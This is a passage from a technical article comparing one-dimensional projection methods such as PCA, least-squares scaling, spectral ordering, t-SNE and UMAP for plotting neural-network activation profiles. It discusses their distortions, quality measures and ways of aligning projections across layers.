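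This suggests letting the points use extra dimensions temporarily. De Leeuw (2019) starts with a solution in full dimension and adds a penalty on every unwanted dimension. As the penalty grows, the arrangement flattens into a line, and points can go around each other before it is completely flat. This found the best solution in some of his one-dimensional examples. Hahsler's *Unidimensional Scaling from Seriation Results* implements another approach, which takes an order from a faster heuristic and computes the positions from it with the formula for t_i. Both methods avoid leaving the order to a random start, though neither guarantees the best one.

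Careless use of least-squares scaling can therefore give worse results than a cruder method. Lacasa and colleagues reduced each snapshot of a changing network to one number in four ways, two based on PCA, one on classical scaling and one on stress. They report that the stress version introduced spurious effects and performed worst. A plausible reason is that their software minimised the stress iteratively and got stuck in local minima. If the fit for an activation profile leaves an image on the wrong side of a class in only one layer, the profile will show a jump that did not occur in the network.

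### Spectral ordering

Archaeologists have long faced the same task of ordering objects when only their similarities are known, for example to arrange graves by age. They call it seriation. *Convex Relaxations for Permutation Problems* (2013) also mentions its use for genetic data, and credits Atkins and colleagues with a 1998 spectral algorithm, which is based on eigenvectors.

The algorithm starts from similarities w_ij, which are large for similar inputs, and minimises

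Σ_(i<j) w_ij (x_i − x_j)²

subject to Σ x_i = 0 and Σ x_i² = 1. Similar inputs are expensive to separate, so they end up close together. The two conditions stop all the inputs from collapsing onto one point.

This problem can be solved by treating the inputs as nodes of a graph whose links have weights w_ij. The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − W, where W contains the weights and D is a diagonal matrix of the total weight at each node. The sum above equals x · Lx. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, with an eigenvector that gives every input the same value, which the first condition rules out. The solution is therefore the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue, often called the Fiedler vector. If the inputs have a linear order in which similarity never increases with distance from an input in either direction, sorting them by the Fiedler vector recovers that order, provided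 the vector has no ties. The calculation needs no starting order, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum as gradient descent can.

In the four-point example, suppose that inputs at most 3 apart are linked with weight 1 and all others have no link. The graph is then a chain from A to B to C to D. Its Fiedler vector is (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65), which puts the inputs in the right order. But A and B are as far apart as C and D, although the original distances were 1 and 3. The graph contains only information about which inputs are neighbours, so the eigenvector cannot reproduce the original distances.

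The method also works poorly when the graph contains groups with no links between them. If the graph has two separate parts, the second eigenvalue is also 0, and all the inputs in each part land on a single point. With ten separate parts, there are ten eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0, and the graph does not determine the order of the parts. The graph can split this way in the last layers of a good classifier, where nearly all of an image's nearest neighbours belong to its own class.

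### t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008. It converts the distances from each input into probabilities of choosing each other input as a neighbour:

p_(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2s_i²) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(−d_ik² / 2s_i²)

Each input i has its own width s_i. The user sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the program adjusts s_i until input i has that many. An input in a sparse region gets a larger width than one in a crowded region. The program then averages the two directions and divides by n, so that p_ij = (p_(j|i) + p_(i|j)) / 2n.

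On the line it computes similar quantities from the positions y_i, using a curve with a longer tail:

q_ij = (1 + (y_i − y_j)²)^(−1) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same expression over all ordered pairs, which makes the q_ij add up to 1. The aim is to make q resemble p by minimising the cost

Σ_(i≠j) p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

A pair with a large p_ij and a small q_ij adds a large penalty, which strongly discourages separating true neighbours. Placing two unrelated inputs close together adds a smaller penalty, because their p_ij is small. This penalty is indirect, since a large q_ij for one pair leaves less of the total for the other pairs.

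Gradient descent moves input i as if every other input j exerted a force on it proportional to

(p_ij − q_ij) (y_j − y_i) / (1 + (y_i − y_j)²)

The part with p_ij pulls neighbours together and the part with q_ij pushes all pairs apart. The layout settles where the two balance.

The repulsion between two points falls to zero when they coincide, so one point can pass through another fairly easily. Passing through a whole group is harder because the repulsion from its members adds up. The attraction from distant neighbours is also weak, falling roughly in inverse proportion to distance. If an image starts on one side of the 9s and its neighbours are on the other, it may stay there. In two dimensions it could usually find a way around. Implementations reduce the problem by multiplying all the p_ij by a constant in the early steps, which makes attraction dominate while the groups are still loose.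 A good starting arrangement, such as the first principal component, also helps.

### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced UMAP in 2018. Like t-SNE, it balances attraction between neighbours against repulsion, but it first builds an explicit graph of nearest neighbours.

For each input i, the program finds the k nearest other inputs, where the user chooses k. Let ρ_i be the distance to the closest of them. The link from i to a neighbour j gets the weight

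v_(j|i) = exp(−max(0, d_ij − ρ_i) / s_i)

with s_i adjusted so that the weights from i add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away it is. The program then merges the two directions by the rule

v_ij = v_(j|i) + v_(i|j) − v_(j|i) v_(i|j)

so a link is strong if it is strong from either end.

For the four points, this gives the links A–B, B–C and C–D the same weight of 1, because B is the nearest neighbour of A, B and D are equally near to C, and C is the nearest neighbour of D. The original distances of 1, 3 and 3 have become equally strong links, as in the chain used for spectral ordering. UMAP thus adapts to the density of the data in each region but discards some information about distance, which also makes the gaps between separate groups unreliable.

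The similarity of two inputs on the line is

w_ij = 1 / (1 + a |y_i − y_j|^(2b))

where a and b are constants that depend on how tightly the user wants points to pack. The program looks for positions that minimise

Σ_(i<j) [ v_ij log(v_ij / w_ij) + (1 − v_ij) log((1 − v_ij) / (1 − w_ij)) ]

The first part penalises neighbours that are far apart, and the second penalises inputs that are close together without being neighbours. With a = b = 1, the penalty for a pair at a distance of 3 is 2.3 if v = 1 and 0.1 if v = 0. At a distance of 0.1, the penalty for a pair with v = 0 is 4.6.

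The penalty for this last pair grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so two inputs that are not neighbours could never change places on a line if they moved smoothly. In practice they can, because the program moves points in finite steps. It repeatedly picks a link at random, pulls its two ends together, and pushes one end away from a few other randomly chosen inputs. A step can carry one point past another, but the steps shrink to zero over the course of the fit, so a point on the wrong side of a large group late in the process will probably stay there.

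The starting positions therefore matter even more than in a plane. By default, UMAP starts from eigenvectors of its own neighbour graph's Laplacian. In one dimension, this is essentially the spectral ordering described above, which the random steps then refine. If the graph has separate parts, UMAP has to arrange them by another rule, and their order along the line can be largely arbitrary.

Cantareira and colleagues note that controlling the alignment and the initialisation could give the vertical axis some meaning, but they leave this outside their paper. They don't report the number of neighbours, the starting positions or the random seed used for their drawings. Anyone reproducing a profile would have to guess these settings, and a different choice might put an image in a different place. UMAP also fits their formal definition of a profile less closely than least-squares scaling does,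 because its loss depends on the dissimilarities only through the neighbour weights.

### Adding an input after the fit

A user who has fitted a line to 2,000 background images will often want to place one more image on it. This is simple with PCA because w and ā are already known. A fifth input with activations (2, 2) would land at 0.86 × (2 − 2.25) + 0.50 × (2 − 0.75) = 0.41, between B and C, and the other four would not move. Classical scaling has a similar formula based on the new input's dissimilarities to the background. In least-squares scaling, the user can hold the background fixed and find the best position for the new point alone. Standard t-SNE has no way to add a point, so the user normally has to rerun it with the new input included.

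UMAP uses the original activations to find the new input's nearest neighbours among the background inputs, and computes link weights to them. It places the new point at the weighted average of the neighbours' positions, then improves this position with a short series of the usual optimization steps while keeping the background points fixed.

On a line, the average of the neighbours' positions can be a poor place to start. Suppose a new image has five equally weighted neighbours, three at position 2 and two at position 8. It starts at 4.4, which may be in the middle of an unrelated class, and has to cross part of that class to reach either group. UMAP adjusts the width s_i for new inputs too, so even an image that resembles nothing in the background gets neighbours with about the usual total weight and lands somewhere among them.

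Cantareira and colleagues project the background and foreground together, but the foreground can also be inserted later. The choice can affect the comparison between an image and its altered copy. In a joint projection, the two may be each other's nearest neighbours in the early layers, and the link between them pulls their positions together. If the user inserts them later, each is linked only to background images, so they land close together only if they have similar neighbours there. The advantage of insertion is that the altered images cannot influence the line on which the user judges them. In a joint projection, this influence is small with one altered image among 2,000, but it could be considerable with hundreds.

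### The methods compared

The step counts below are approximate, are given for n inputs, and exclude measuring the dissimilarities. "Up to a flip" means that only the direction of the line is arbitrary.

| Method | What it preserves | Cost | Deterministic? | Accepts new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance along one direction | Low; one eigenvector | Yes, up to a flip | Yes, exactly |
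| Classical scaling | Centred products, mainly large distances | n³, or about n² per iteration for one eigenvector | Yes, up to a flip | Yes, by formula |
| Least-squares scaling | All distances | n!/2 orders if exhaustive; about n² per iteration otherwise | Only if exhaustive or with a fixed start | Yes, with the background fixed |
| Spectral ordering | Order and closeness of similar inputs | One eigenvector; low if the graph has few links | Yes, up to a flip, if the graph is connected | Approximately, by averaging neighbours |
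| t-SNE | Close neighbours | n² per iteration, or n log n with approximations | Only with a fixed start and seed | Not in its standard form |
| UMAP | Close neighbours | Roughly n log n | Only with a fixed seed | Yes, approximately |

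## What a single dimension distorts

Most sets of distances cannot fit exactly on a line, whatever software is used. Some inputs that are far apart in the layer end up close together on the line, and some neighboring inputs end up far apart. The amount of distortion depends on how the inputs are arranged in the layer, so it can vary between layers.

### Classes at equal distances

Suppose the centres of three classes, A, B and C, are all 1 apart in some layer, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Least-squares scaling puts them at −2/3, 0 and 2/3 on a line. Neighbouring classes are 2/3 apart and the outer two are 4/3 apart, so every distance is wrong by 1/3 and the stress is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. The stress is the same whichever class is in the middle. If it is B, A looks twice as far from C as from B, although the two distances are equal in the layer.

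The distortion can be worse for individual images. Suppose an image lies exactly halfway between A and C in the layer, 0.5 from each and 0.87 from B. If the classes keep their positions on the line, the position with the lowest stress for this image is 0.29 (or, by symmetry, −0.29). At 0.29, the image is 0.29 from B, 0.38 from C and 0.96 from A, so the class farthest from it in the layer is the closest on the line. A profile that passes through a class's band is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the image as similar to that class.

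The problem grows with the number of classes. If the closest two of n points on a line are g apart, the outermost two are at least (n − 1)g apart, so the largest distance is at least n − 1 times the smallest. For ten classes that are all 1 apart, this ratio should be 1, but on a line it is at least 9. Least-squares scaling gives a ratio of exactly 9 because it spaces the classes 0.2 apart, which puts the outermost two 1.8 apart. Only 5 of the 45 distances are correct, the stress is 12, and all 1,814,400 distinct orders fit equally well.

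A plane distorts equal distances less than a line does. If seven classes are equally far apart, placing them on a line makes the largest distance between two classes at least 6 times the smallest. In a plane, six can form a regular hexagon with the seventh at its centre, which lowers the ratio to 2. Keeping n classes exactly equidistant takes n − 1 dimensions.

Equal distances are a realistic case for classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho showed in 2020 that if training continues after a classifier stops making errors on its training data, the class means in the last hidden layer tend towards equal distances from one another. They called this neural collapse. The order of the classes on the line can therefore be least meaningful in the layer that separates them best.

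### What mathematics guarantees for a line

The theory of metric embeddings studies how well distances between points can be preserved when the points are mapped into another space. Each pair of points has a ratio of new distance to old distance, and the distortion is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. It equals 1 when the mapping scales all distances by the same factor. If n points are all the same distance from each other, placing them on a line gives a distortion of at least n − 1.

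Jiří Matoušek proved in 1990 that the distortion never has to be much worse than this, because any n points, whatever their distances, fit on a line with a distortion at most proportional to n. That is a very weak guarantee for 2,000 background images. Finding the best line is also hard. Bădoiu and colleagues proved in 2005 that for some sets of distances, even getting within a certain power of n of the smallest possible distortion is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases.

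One badly placed pair is enough to make the distortion large, so Yuri Rabinovich studied an average version in 2003. In this version, no distance may grow, and the distortion is the mean original distance divided by the mean distance on the line. He proved that for some large families of distances, such as shortest paths in any network that can be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing, the average distortion stays below a fixed constant however many points there are.

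The average distortion can be low even when several classes share the same value. If five of the ten classes are placed at 0 and the other five at 1, then 25 of the 45 pairs keep their distance of 1 and the other 20 have a distance of 0. The average distortion is only 45/25 = 1.8, yet each class is indistinguishable from four others, so someone reading a profile can't tell which of the five an image has joined.

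### How many dimensions a layer occupies

One number would be enough if the activations in a layer lay along a single curve. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if it winds through a 4,096-dimensional space.

A common way to estimate it, called TwoNN, uses only each input's two nearest neighbours. If T₁ and T₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbour, the estimate is

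D = 1 / (mean of log(T₂ / T₁) over all inputs)

For points scattered evenly in D dimensions, the median ratio T₂/T₁ of the distances to a point's second-nearest and nearest neighbours is 2^(1/D). This is 2 on a line but 1.035 in 20 dimensions, where the second-nearest neighbour is typically only 3.5% farther away than the nearest.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension for real layers are well above 1. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (2016) applied a PCA-based method to three late layers of the image classifier VGG and obtained values of around 100. In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to several image classifiers and found that the estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Valeriani, Doimo and Cuturello found the same rise and fall in transformers trained on protein sequences and on images, in *The geometry of hidden representations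 of large transformer models* (2023).

The intrinsic dimension of language model layers is also far below their width. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it peaks at about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 units per layer, which is 1–3% of the width. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also finds values far below the width in models with more than 3,500 units per layer, using the last token's vector for samples of 10,000 texts. The values peak in the middle layers of every model, and some models have a second, later peak. Layers therefore have far fewer dimensions than units, but still many more than one. If a layer's variance were spread equally over 20 directions, the first principal component would account for 5% of it.

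These figures are less reliable than they look. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports that TwoNN and related estimators underestimate the true intrinsic dimension, with an error that grows steeply as that dimension increases. The true value also cannot rise with depth, as parts of the curves do. Standard layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor (for attention layers, this requires bounded inputs), and a theorem shows that such a mapping cannot increase intrinsic dimension. The estimates therefore do not follow the true value even approximately. For language models, the true value is zero in a strict sense, because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many inputs.

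Schulte and Rügamer then examined what does affect the estimates. In three language models, the distances from an input to its nearest and 64th-nearest neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers. The ratios between these distances moved towards 1, which raised the estimate. The inputs had become more evenly spaced. This matters for activation profiles whatever the estimate is called, because a line reproduces even spacing worst.

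A low estimate can also be misleading. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate of a cloud of points by a large factor lowers the measured dimension to about 1, although the other coordinates still vary. A line would then reproduce the distances very well but could still miss the differences between classes. Suppose one unit varies between 0 and 1,000 for reasons unrelated to the class, while two classes differ by 5 in another unit. The best line follows the first unit and mixes the classes completely, even though its relative error is very small.

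### False neighbours and missing neighbours

Placing inputs on a line can create false neighbours, which are close on the line but not in the layer, and missing neighbours, which are close in the layer but not on the line. Avoiding one kind of error often means accepting the other.

Twelve copies of an image, each rotated 30 degrees further than the one before, might have activations that form a ring with a radius of 1. Neighbours on the ring are then 0.52 apart. One way to fit the ring on a line is to cut it open and straighten it. Eleven of the twelve neighbouring pairs stay 0.52 apart, but the two images at the cut end up 5.7 apart and become missing neighbours. The other way is to flatten the ring, as PCA does. No neighbours move apart, but images from opposite sides, up to 2 apart, land on the same spot and become false neighbours. If the ring is cut, an image that moves one small step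 around it from one layer to the next can cross the whole axis, which would look like a diverging point on a profile.

Trustworthiness measures false neighbours. For n inputs and neighbourhoods of size k, it is

T = 1 − 2 / (n k (2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_(j in F_i) (r_ij − k)

where F_i contains the inputs that are among the k nearest to i on the line but not in the layer, and r_ij is the rank of j when all inputs are sorted by their distance from i in the layer. A perfect projection scores 1, and a random order scores about 0.5. Continuity uses the same formula for missing neighbours, with ranks taken from the line.

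The scores are easy to overestimate. For example, in a set of 2,000 images with ten neighbours each, every image could have one false neighbour that ranks 1,000th in the layer, halfway down the list. Trustworthiness would still be 0.95, even though one neighbour in ten is essentially random.

Two other measures use all pairs instead of neighbourhoods. Stress depends on scale, so users usually divide it by the sum of the squared original distances, which gives 0.11 for the three classes and 0.27 for the ten. The rank correlation of distances sorts all pairs by distance, once in the layer and once on the line, and compares the two orders. It ignores the sizes of the errors. For the four-point example in the previous section, it is 0.99 for the least-squares line, even though that line shortens one distance from 3 to about 2. When the classes are equally distant, the rank correlation is undefined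 because all the distances in the layer are tied.

All of these measures are normally averaged over the whole dataset. This is a drawback for activation profiles because a reader looks at two lines, and one of them can be badly misplaced even when the average over 2,000 background images is excellent. Trustworthiness can also be calculated for a single input by dropping the sum over i and the factor 1/n from its formula. Doing this for the image and its altered copy in every layer would show in which layers their positions are least reliable.

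### How far to trust t-SNE and UMAP

The doctoral thesis *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization* (Machado dos Reis, 2026) scores several projection methods on samples of up to 5,000 inputs. The table shows three of the datasets: MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and Spambase, which describes each email by 57 numbers. "True neighbours" is the share of neighbours in the layout that are also neighbours in the data. The thesis appears to rescale correlations to run from 0 to 1, so the last column converts them back to the usual range of −1 to 1.

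| Dataset | Method | Trustworthiness | Continuity | True neighbours | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | UMAP | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| MNIST | t-SNE | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| USPS | UMAP | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| USPS | t-SNE | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Spambase | UMAP | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Spambase | t-SNE | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

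More than half of the neighbours are false, even where trustworthiness is above 0.9. For UMAP on MNIST, the two scores together imply that an average false neighbour ranks about 500 places too low in a list of 5,000. Such a neighbour probably often belongs to the same class, so the layout shows roughly where an image belongs but not which images are most like it. Distances in the layout are even less reliable, since a correlation of 0.4 means that they account for only about 16% of the variation in the original distances. Isomap, which tries to preserve distances measured along the surface on which the data lie, reaches correlations of 0.54 to 0.69 on the same datasets, but only 15 to 23% of its neighbours are true.

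Figures for UMAP on a line would be more useful here, but the thesis tests only two-dimensional layouts. The best layout on a line can't be better than the best in a plane, because any layout on a line also fits in a plane. The two-dimensional figures are therefore more likely to overstate the quality of an activation profile than to understate it, although a particular run of UMAP could do better on a line.

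Machado dos Reis also tested whether a high score shows that a projection is good. In the experiment, one neural network learned to predict the quality score of each point, and a second learned to move the points so that the predicted score rose. The experiment covered six datasets, four projection methods and 17 quality measures, in 480 combinations of settings. Many of the resulting layouts were visibly useless, with classes mixed together and points crushed into a corner, but scored almost as well as the originals. One layout of human activity data collapsed in this way but lost only about 0.02 in trustworthiness. For an Isomap layout of MNIST, trustworthiness even rose from 0.76 to 0.91.

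A further step spread the points out again and produced natural-looking layouts with rings and dumbbell shapes that had no basis in the data, yet their scores hardly changed. The thesis concludes that a low score on these measures is a reason to reject a projection, but a high score cannot confirm that its patterns are real.

The layouts were designed to score misleadingly well on the measures. According to the thesis, an ordinary projection is unlikely to end up in such a state, though it could. The result mainly limits what a user can claim from a high score, but it also shows which measures to combine. Optimising for neighbourhoods usually lowered the correlation of distances, so a projection that scores well on both neighbourhood preservation and distance correlation is more credible than one that scores well on trustworthiness and continuity, which tend to rise together.

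Cluster shapes can also mislead. Another method from the thesis, ShaRP, lets the user choose the shape of the clusters in advance. On MNIST, it drew the digits as ellipses, squares, triangles or patches on a sphere, and trustworthiness stayed between 0.73 and 0.75 for every shape. On a line, a cluster's shape is just its width and the density of points along it, so a narrow band in a profile may not mean that the layer represents a class more compactly.

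The positions of clusters can also depend on the sample. In an example that the thesis reproduces from earlier work, t-SNE placed the digit clusters very differently as the MNIST sample grew from 2,000 images to 100,000.

### Do constant errors stay constant?

Cantareira and colleagues mainly want to show the distances that change between layers, so a constant error matters less to them. They argue that alignment helps because it favours placing the error in the same pairs at every layer. If the line misrepresents a distance that hardly changes, it should do so in much the same way throughout, and the reader will see no false movement.

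The three classes show both the strength and the limit of this argument. Suppose that A and C are 1.1 apart in one layer and 0.9 apart in the next, while B stays 1 away from both. In the first layer, the best line has B in the middle, with A and C 1.4 apart. In the second, the best line has A or C in the middle. If C is in the middle, the distance between A and C on the line falls from 1.4 to 0.6, so a change of 0.2 in the layer looks like a change of 0.8. The distance between A and B on the line rises from 0.7 to 1.3, although it is the same in both layers.

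Alignment can prevent this. Keeping B in the middle of the second layer raises the stress only from 0.27 to 0.40, and the distance between A and C then falls from 1.4 to 1.27, which is close to the real change. The argument therefore holds well when changes are small. With a larger change, keeping the old order raises the stress more, and at some point the fit abruptly switches to a new order. Distances on the line then jump, including some that changed little or not at all in the layer.

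The argument also assumes that the total error is about the same in each layer. Schulte and Rügamer's results make this doubtful. In the language models they studied, the variance spread over more directions in the early layers and then concentrated in fewer, and they found similar patterns in image classifiers. A line probably loses more information where the variance is more spread out, so errors may grow and shrink with depth even if alignment keeps the inputs in the same order.

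Two images may also stay together on the profile even though they separate in the layer, if they separate in a direction that the line doesn't represent. Cantareira and colleagues expect alignment to keep errors stable, but they didn't measure this effect. Comparing distances on the line with distances in the layer, for the same pairs of images across successive layers, would test it directly.

### A test in one dimension: changing networks

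In their comparison, Lacasa and colleagues reduced each snapshot of a changing network to one number. This is one of the few systematic tests of how much information survives in a single dimension. Each series of numbers resembles an activation profile, with time in place of depth, but all the snapshots share one line, while a profile needs a new line for every layer.

Lacasa and colleagues first tested the methods on six artificial series of 500 numbers, which were already one-dimensional. Classical scaling and one of their two versions of PCA recovered all six perfectly, up to a shift, a flip or a change of scale. The version of scaling that minimised stress usually put between 1% and 15% of the points on the wrong side of zero. Since a perfect one-dimensional solution existed, these errors came entirely from the fitting. They left this version out of most of the later tests.

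The other methods did well on networks with known behaviour:

- **Periodicity.** In one test, every link followed a cycle of 100 steps, under so much noise that no single link showed it. The cycle was clearly visible in the one-dimensional series. In another, the methods detected a cycle when only 10% of the links took part in it.
- **Memory.** When links depended on their last three states, the correlations in the series showed approximately the right pattern, level for three steps and then decaying.
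- **Change points.** When the cycle of a network changed from 50 steps to 60 halfway through, the series changed at the same point.
- **Chaos.** Two nearly identical states of a chaotic network moved apart at a rate close to the theoretical value of ln 2. This was an easy test, because the snapshots came from a sequence built to be one-dimensional.

Two real datasets gave similar results. Thirty days of emails among 1,800 people showed a weekly cycle, and the first component accounted for about 62% of the variance. In a primary school, contacts among 243 pupils had a memory of about 47 minutes, roughly the length of a lesson, and the first component accounted for more than 92%. Much of that share reflected the changing number of contacts. When Lacasa and colleagues added random links so that every snapshot had the same number, the share fell to about 17%. The series still showed memory, but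 over a longer period.

A line can therefore lose most of the variance and still show that something changes over time, and roughly when. This is encouraging for the search for diverging points. But the properties that survived describe whole series of 30 to 2,000 snapshots, in which errors in single positions can average out, whereas a diverging point depends on the positions of just two images in two neighbouring layers.

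What the number represents can also depend on the method used to compute it. In one of the periodic networks, the number of links varied slightly from snapshot to snapshot. The PCA series had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of links, while the classical scaling series had a correlation of only about 0.25, yet both showed the cycle correctly. Likewise, two activation profiles of the same image could change at the same layer but show the image moving towards different things.

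## Keeping the lines of successive layers comparable

Least-squares scaling placed the example inputs A, B, C and D at −2.50, −1.56, 1.00 and 3.06. Suppose the next layer leaves every distance between them unchanged. A separate fit could just as well return 2.50, 1.56, −1.00 and −3.06, since a mirror image has the same stress. The profile of A would then rise by 5 and that of D would fall by about 6, even though the distances between the inputs are the same in both layers.

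When a whole layer comes out mirrored, all the lines cross at one point, so a reader can recognise the error. A spurious change in the order of the classes is harder to spot because, like a real change, it moves some inputs and leaves others in place. It can happen whenever several orders fit almost equally well, for instance when the classes are about equally far apart. Cantareira and Paulovich projected the activations for 2,000 images of digits from the last two hidden layers of a small convolutional network, which give similar outputs. They ran standard UMAP with the same starting parameters for both layers, but groups of digits still changed places.

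Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, attribute such changes in t-SNE and UMAP to their random steps and many local minima. They also found sudden changes with PCA, which has no random steps, when two directions have nearly equal variance and swap ranks. On a line, this replaces the only direction shown. Suppose four images have activations (1.1, 1), (1.1, −1), (−1.1, 1) and (−1.1, −1) in two units. They vary most in the first unit, so PCA places them at 1.1, 1.1, −1.1 and −1.1. If the next layer turns the activations into (1, 1.1), (1, −1.1), (−1, 1.1) and (−1, −1.1), the second unit varies most, and the positions become 1.1, −1.1, 1.1 and −1.1. No activation has changed by more than 0.1, yet the second and third images have swapped ends of the line.

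### Flipping and Procrustes matching

The simplest remedy is to fit each line separately and reverse it if it runs in the opposite direction to the one before. Jäckle and colleagues do this in Temporal MDS, their method for plotting network traffic. Consecutive time windows share some records, which therefore have a position in both fits. If more than half of these records change sign, the program reverses all the signs in the later window. They also tried squaring the positions, which makes mirror images identical, but then records from opposite sides of zero overlapped.

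In an activation profile every input appears in every layer, so all of them can take part in the vote. Counting signs gives an input near zero, which may change sign by accident, as much weight as one at the far end. A better rule uses the positions themselves. Let p_i and q_i be the positions of input i in two successive layers, both centred on zero, and let s be 1 or −1. The squared mismatch between the lines is

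Σ_i (p_i − s·q_i)² = Σ_i p_i² + Σ_i q_i² − 2s Σ_i p_i q_i

Only the last term depends on s, so the second line needs flipping exactly when Σ p_i q_i is negative.

This rule is the one-dimensional case of Procrustes matching, which moves one arrangement of points as close as possible to another without changing its shape. In *Visualizing Representational Dynamics with Multidimensional Scaling Alignment*, Lin, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2019) applied it to recordings from the brains of monkeys looking at 100 images from five categories. They used multidimensional scaling to make a separate map of the responses in each short time window, took one map as a reference, and rotated or reflected the others to match it. They then replaced the reference with the average of the matched maps and repeated the process until the reference stopped changing. In the aligned maps, the categories began to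 separate about 80 milliseconds after an image appeared and were farthest apart at about 150 milliseconds.

Lin and colleagues allowed no stretching or shrinking because they wanted to see the categories move apart and together. Rotation and reflection leave every distance within a window unchanged, so their alignment adds no distortion beyond that of the multidimensional scaling. Flipping a line also preserves distances and adds no distortion.

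However, flipping cannot repair a changed order. Suppose classes A, B and C lie at −2/3, 0 and 2/3 in one layer, and a separate fit puts them in the order A, C, B at the same three positions in the next. Without a flip, B and C each move by 2/3. With a flip, they move just as far and A also moves by 4/3. A line cannot be rotated, so no other option remains. A plane can be, but Cantareira and Paulovich report that Procrustes matching could not put the digit groups back in place there either. Two groups that have exchanged places need to move relative to the rest, which no rigid movement can do.

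### Pulling inputs towards their other positions

To keep the order stable, the program has to use information from other layers while it fits each line. It can start each fit from the positions in the previous layer or add a penalty for moving away from them.

Rauber, Falcão and Telea chose a penalty for Dynamic t-SNE in 2016. In the form that Cantareira and Paulovich give, the cost at step t is

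C[t] = C_tsne[t] + (λ / 2N) Σ_i ‖p_i[t] − p_i[t+1]‖²

where N is the number of inputs, p_i[t] is the position of input i at step t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method was meant for data that change over time, but the formula also works for layers if their distances are on a common scale. Each step affects only its immediate neighbours directly, so information takes many iterations to travel through a long sequence.

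Hilasaca and Paulovich compare every layer with a single guide in Visual Feature Fusion (2019), a system for combining different descriptions of the same data. The program averages the distance between each pair of inputs over all the descriptions and projects these averages to get guide positions p̄_i. On a line, it would then fit each description t by minimising

(1 − λ) · C_stress[t] + (λ / N²) Σ_i Σ_j ( |p̄_i − p̄_j| − |p̄_i − p_j[t]| )²

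The second term is zero when every input sits at its guide position. The guide stays fixed throughout, which makes the layers easy to compare but may pull them towards an arrangement that matches none of them. If two images are 1 apart in half of the layers and 9 apart in the other half, their average distance is 5, which is not their distance in any layer. Cantareira and Paulovich also object that a method based on stress is poor at showing neighbourhoods and clusters.

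The umap-learn library includes a related method called AlignedUMAP. The user specifies which points correspond in successive datasets, and the program pulls each point towards its counterparts in several preceding and following datasets. The datasets may have different numbers of columns, so the method can handle layers of different widths.

### The general alignment model

Cantareira and Paulovich wanted a penalty that would work with any projection method fitted by gradient descent. After dividing each layer's activations by their mean length, they give layer t the cost

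C[t] = (1 − λ) · C_projection[t] + λ · γ · C_alignment[t]

where C_projection is the ordinary cost of the chosen method, such as UMAP. The alignment cost is

C_alignment[t] = (1 / 2N) Σ_i d(p_i[t], p̄_i)

where d is a distance and p̄_i is the current mean position of input i over all layers. Unlike the guide in Visual Feature Fusion, this mean changes during the fit as the layers change. Every layer contributes to it, so the first layer can influence the last without passing through those in between.

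The factor γ is needed because projection methods have costs of very different sizes. Without it, a value of λ that works for one method might be far too weak or too strong for another. Cantareira and Paulovich set

γ = |∇C_projection[t]| / |∇C_alignment[t]|

so that the two gradients have the same length and λ alone determines their relative strength. With λ = 0.1, the projection pulls nine times as hard as the alignment. They also allow a fixed γ = 1, in which case the effect of λ depends on the method.

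For the descent itself they print the gradient

∇C[t] = (1 − λ) ∇C_projection[t] + λγ (p[t] − p̄)

The printed gradient does not match the alignment cost above. Its term p[t] − p̄ grows with the point's distance from the mean, as the gradient of half the squared distance does, whereas the gradient of a plain distance has the same length however far away the point is. (The constant 1/N also differs, but γ can absorb it.) In an activation profile, a squared distance pulls hardest on the inputs that move most between layers, which are the ones a reader is looking for, while a plain distance pulls equally on inputs near and far from their means. The program presumably follows the printed gradient, so the calculations below use squared distances.

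Cantareira and Paulovich applied the model to UMAP and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 test images each time. They used a network with four layers of 20 units, a small convolutional network, and the much larger VGG16, which they fitted with two new layers of 1,024 units. In the four layers of the small convolutional network, the digits 4, 7 and 9 stayed together at the top of the map and 3, 5 and 8 at the bottom, while the gaps between classes became clearer with depth. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 and the small network had similar accuracies of 74% and 70%, but the groups in VGG16's maps were more compact.

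Their one numerical comparison uses the last hidden layers of the two smaller networks on MNIST. They measured the distances between class centres in the maps and in the original activations, and averaged the differences. The average was 0.3688 for aligned UMAP, about a quarter lower than the 0.5015 for Dynamic t-SNE. This is weak evidence for the alignment model, because t-SNE is known to reproduce distances between clusters poorly, so part of the gap may come from using UMAP. They give no figure for UMAP without alignment and no spread over repeated runs, and they leave measuring the trade-off between fidelity and alignment to future work. All their maps have two dimensions. Cantareira and colleagues' later article on vector fields also uses two dimensions, with λ = 0.1 in every experiment.

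### What alignment does to a real jump

A penalty on movement could also hide real movement, and none of these papers includes an estimate of how much. The calculation below, which is not from them, considers one input at a time and assumes quadratic costs. Real projection costs are roughly quadratic only near a minimum.

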